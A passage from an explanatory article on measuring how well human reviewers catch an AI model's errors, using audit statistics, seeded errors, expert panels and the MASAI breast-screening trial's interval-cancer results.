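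Averages over reviewers can mislead too. If one doctor corrects half of the model's errors and another corrects a tenth, the average of 30% describes neither. Pitawela, Carneiro and Chen (2026), in *L2CU*, therefore calculate their measures for each person before averaging over people. In their system the model makes the final decision, so they measure the share of each person's wrong labels that the model corrects and the share of correct labels that it changes to wrong ones. One flaw is that a person who makes no mistakes gets a correction rate of zero, which lowers the average.

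A fair comparison also has to use the same model answers in every condition, because otherwise the items the model gets wrong could differ between conditions. Even then, small differences in procedure can reverse a result. Shi and colleagues discovered that their unassisted condition for one dataset included older ratings by mistake, giving it about seven votes per question instead of three. Larger panels vote more accurately, so assistance looked harmful when it wasn't. On the cultural questions, their software discarded 25.8% of the unassisted ratings because people had typed answers in an unexpected format, but almost none of the ratings from the subtask condition, where the form controlled the format. That error accounted for most of the apparent benefit of the subtasks on those questions.

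### How many trusted labels a test needs

The human's accuracy on the model's errors is expensive to measure, because someone has to find the errors first. If people are right on a share p of n model errors, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96·√(p(1−p)/n). The margin is widest when p is 0.5, so a margin of 5 percentage points takes

n = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 385 errors.

If the model is wrong on 10% of items, finding 385 errors takes about 3,850 items with trusted labels. If it is wrong on 2%, finding that many takes 19,250 items, so a better model is harder to test. Comparing two conditions is harder still, because even with 385 errors in each, the difference between them has a margin of error of about 7 points. Xu and colleagues' test of assistance contained only about 76 model errors, which helps explain why they couldn't distinguish a 5.3-point gain from chance.

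A hospital could find the model's errors faster by labelling only the items on which the model has low confidence, but the test would then miss the errors it makes with high confidence. At the model's error rates in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, finding 385 errors takes about 975 labels among the low-confidence sentences and 5,070 among the others.

Reporting results separately for each type of item multiplies the number of items needed. The rare type from earlier accounts for only 12 model errors in every 1,000 items, so finding 385 such errors takes about 32,000 random items, or about 640 if staff can pick out items of that type beforehand.

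These calculations treat every human answer as a separate piece of evidence. If the same few people answer everything, the result may be a precise estimate for those people but weak evidence about their colleagues.

### When an audit finds nothing

Auditing a random sample of confident answers takes less work than checking them all, and often the auditor finds no errors. If 1% of the confident answers were wrong, a random 300 would contain no errors with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if an auditor checks 300 and finds no errors, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. For n audited cases with no errors, this upper limit is about 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases. A single error among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%.

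This assumes that the auditor recognises every error in the sample. If the auditor recognises only 30% of them, the 1% limit applies only to the errors they would notice, and the limit on all errors can be no lower than about 3.3%.

Suppose 1.2% of a hospital's confident answers are wrong. An auditor who recognises every error has a 2.7% chance of finding none in 300 cases. An auditor who recognises 30% of the errors has a 34% chance of finding none. An auditor who makes all the same errors as the model will find none, however many cases they check.

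### Three sources of truth

A hospital can measure what an auditor or reviewer misses only if it knows some of the right answers from another source.

Seeding errors is the test that requires the least labeling. Staff insert wrong answers into the queue and count how many the reviewers catch. Because staff know where these errors are, they can test reviewers on 385 of them without collecting 3,850 trusted labels to find them. The catch rate can also be used to estimate how many natural errors the queue contained. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 seeded errors and 16 natural ones, and the two kinds are equally easy to catch, the queue contained about 20 natural errors and reviewers missed about four.

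Natural errors may be harder to catch than seeded ones. People can only plant errors they can imagine, and if they share the reviewers' blind spot, the errors in it will be missing from both counts. Seeded errors can also be too obvious to be useful. Shi and colleagues rejected a set of programs with planted backdoors as test material because a model already answered 95.8% of the items correctly.

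Expert adjudication can be used to check for naturally occurring errors. Specialists examine a sample of cases, ideally without seeing the earlier answers, and decide what the right answer was. They have more skill and time than the ordinary reviewers, but they may have no better evidence. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* describes a second look at 15 cancers that an AI system had missed on mammograms (breast X-rays) and 11 that human readers had missed. On this second look, the readers' median estimate of the chance of malignancy was 15% for the cancers the AI had missed and 30% for those that people had missed. In 29% of their readings of the AI's misses, they saw no lesion. Their agreement on lesion visibility was barely better than chance. A panel like this, working only from the image, would often have confirmed the AI's mistake.

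Even a small rate of wrong labels can distort the most important measure. Shi and colleagues accepted only datasets whose labels were at least 90% accurate, but that threshold would be too low for the running example. If a random 10% of the labels were wrong, the model would appear to make 180 errors instead of 100, and half of those would be right answers with wrong labels. At φ = 0.4, the human would appear to correct 23% of the model's errors instead of 32%. The problem is smaller on Shi and colleagues' tasks because their models were wrong about a third of the time.

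Later outcomes are the strongest source of correct answers when they exist, because they don't depend on anyone's reading of the original evidence. If a cancer grows into a lump after a mammogram was read as clear, that reading was wrong, even if every human reader and every model agreed with it. However, such outcomes may take years to appear.

### The MASAI trial

Some women receive a clear result from breast screening and then learn that they have breast cancer before their next screening. Doctors call these cases interval cancers. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) used them to judge a pipeline of radiologists and AI.

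Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women in the Swedish national programme to one of two procedures. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other, the AI system Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists also saw the AI's marks on suspicious areas, so the AI both routed the mammograms and assisted the people reading them.

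The table combines the detection and workload results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) with the final results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The approximate counts of interval cancers are derived from the published rates.

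| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | about 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | about 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity (share of known cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer who were cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

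The AI procedure found 29% more cancers with 44.2% fewer readings, and false alarms didn't rise significantly. The main question was whether it would miss more cancers. Gommers and colleagues aimed to rule out an increase in interval cancers of 20% or more, and did. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, presents the 12% as a reduction, but a difference that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41).

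The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation, because the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 would probably have been found at the next screening, and others might have been overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have caused harm. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that none of the trial's three main analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

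### What interval cancers show about joint misses

MASAI shows how many cancers got past the whole pipeline and surfaced during follow-up, but not how many of those both the AI and the radiologists missed. For some of the roughly 82 interval cancers in the AI group, the AI may have given a low score and the radiologists seen nothing. For others, the AI may have marked the cancer and the radiologists dismissed the mark. The rest may have been invisible on the mammogram or grown later. Only the first case is clearly a joint miss. Because the radiologists in this group saw the AI's output, the trial also can't show what they would have caught alone.

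The standard group could provide the answer, since its radiologists worked without AI. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Allegretto that the team is now running the same AI on that group's mammograms. The team is also reviewing the interval cancers to see which were visible in retrospect. These results should show how many known cancers were caught by the radiologists alone, the AI alone, both or neither.

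Smaller studies have already made this comparison, and they suggest that the overlap is large. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* found that, in a Norwegian programme, the tenth of mammograms with the highest AI scores included 93% of the cancers that radiologists had found, but only 38% of the interval cancers, which radiologists hadn't found. That 38% is well above the 10% expected by chance, but it may be an overestimate, because the study didn't check whether the AI had marked the right place.

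In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (Moshina, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists re-examined the screening mammograms of 46 interval cancers from Bergen, knowing where each cancer was. Two radiologists had originally read each mammogram without AI.

| What the radiologists saw on looking again | Cancers | AI marked the right place |
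|---|---|---|
| Obvious signs | 8 | 5 |
| Subtle signs that might have justified more tests | 10 | 5 |
| Non-specific signs | 9 | 5 |
| Nothing | 19 | 1 |

The original readers and the AI both missed three of the eight obvious cancers. The AI would therefore have offered a correction for five of the eight. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for that proportion runs from about 24% to 91%. The three radiologists were also judging in hindsight, which can make signs look more obvious than they were.

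Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, reduced that problem by mixing 90 normal mammograms with the ones that preceded interval cancers. Their three radiologists didn't know which were which. Of 119 interval cancers with AI scores, the radiologists thought 37 needed further investigation. The AI gave 19 of these a score of at least 50 out of 100, but 10 scored below 25. The original screening had led to further tests for 15 of the 37, and those tests missed the cancer, so not all 37 were oversights.

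The other 82 are more worrying. The radiologists still saw no reason for further tests, and the AI gave a score of at least 50 to only 13.4% of them, the same share as in a reference group without cancer. Better reading by the radiologists or the AI probably wouldn't find many of these cancers, because the images may not contain the necessary information.

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) can reveal missed cancers without years of waiting. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* covers patients with earlier breast surgery or biopsy clips. The AI marked the right place for only 3 of their 18 interval cancers, while MRI revealed 9.

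The ScreenTrustMRI trial used MRI more systematically. It invited women whose mammograms had been clear but whose AI scores were in the top 6.9%, and randomly assigned them to MRI or no MRI (*AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*). Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports that "early detection failure" was more than five times as common without MRI. This is good evidence that the AI can identify women whose cancers radiologists miss, but the trial could not find cancers that both missed, because the AI had flagged every woman in it. To find those, researchers would have to scan a random sample of women whom both the radiologists and the AI had cleared. If missed cancers were as common among these women as interval cancers were in MASAI's AI group, finding 385 would take about 250,000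 scans.

A pipeline can miss a cancer that its AI detects, because the radiologist may not act on the AI's mark. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* summarises a 2021 study by Lång and colleagues of 429 interval cancers. The AI gave 143 of them the highest score, 96 of those had visible signs, and the AI had marked the right place in 83. They concluded that AI could reduce interval cancers by 19.3%, but that would happen only if radiologists acted on all 83 marks. The reduction in MASAI was smaller, at 12%, though its wide confidence interval includes 19.3%.

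### Why a test expires

A test measures how one model and one group of reviewers perform when they work together in one way on one mix of items. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* calculates a combined result for MASAI and two other prospective studies but advises against using it, because the studies addressed different questions. In one, AI replaced one of two radiologists, while in another it assisted a single reader. A hospital that adopts MASAI's software but changes who reads which mammograms can't assume it will get MASAI's results.

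A model update can improve accuracy without catching more of what human reviewers miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares versions 1.7 and 2.1 of a mammography system, apparently the one used in MASAI. The newer version gave the highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, the share went from 45.0% to 44.5%. The update therefore helped with cancers that radiologists were already catching, and it made the AI's misses overlap more with theirs.

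Reviewers also change, sometimes because of the model. Sánchez cites a study of colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI. The doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these examinations before they began using AI routinely and in 22.4% afterwards. The study only compared two periods, so something else may have caused the fall. But if the doctors did lose skill, a hospital that measured its doctors before installing the software would overestimate how many of the software's errors they can now correct.

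A model that did well on old items can do poorly on new ones. Sánchez also describes a sepsis model, already in use in hospitals, that had only a 63% chance of ranking a patient with sepsis above one without when researchers tested it on other data. Guessing would give 50%. Differences in equipment can also cause failures. In the study by Subelack and colleagues, the AI couldn't read about half of the selected mammograms because the images came from incompatible older machines.

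After some changes, the hospital needs to repeat only part of the test. If only the model changes, the hospital can run the new version on stored cases and compare its answers with the trusted labels and the doctors' unassisted answers, which are still valid. It has to collect the assisted answers again, because the doctors who gave them saw the old model's output. If the reviewers change, the hospital can keep the labels and the model's answers but needs new human answers. If the cases change, it needs a new set of cases, with new labels and new answers from the model and the reviewers.

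Outcome data arrive too slowly to keep up with all these changes. MASAI enrolled its last participant in December 2022 and published its interval-cancer results in January 2026, by which time researchers were already testing version 2.1 of Transpara. A larger trial has begun in England and will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). At MASAI's rate, that many women would have about 1,100 interval cancers, enough to study joint misses in some detail. Until those results are available, hospitals that update their software will have to rely on seeded errors, expert panels and random audits to check whether their radiologists still catch what the new version misses.
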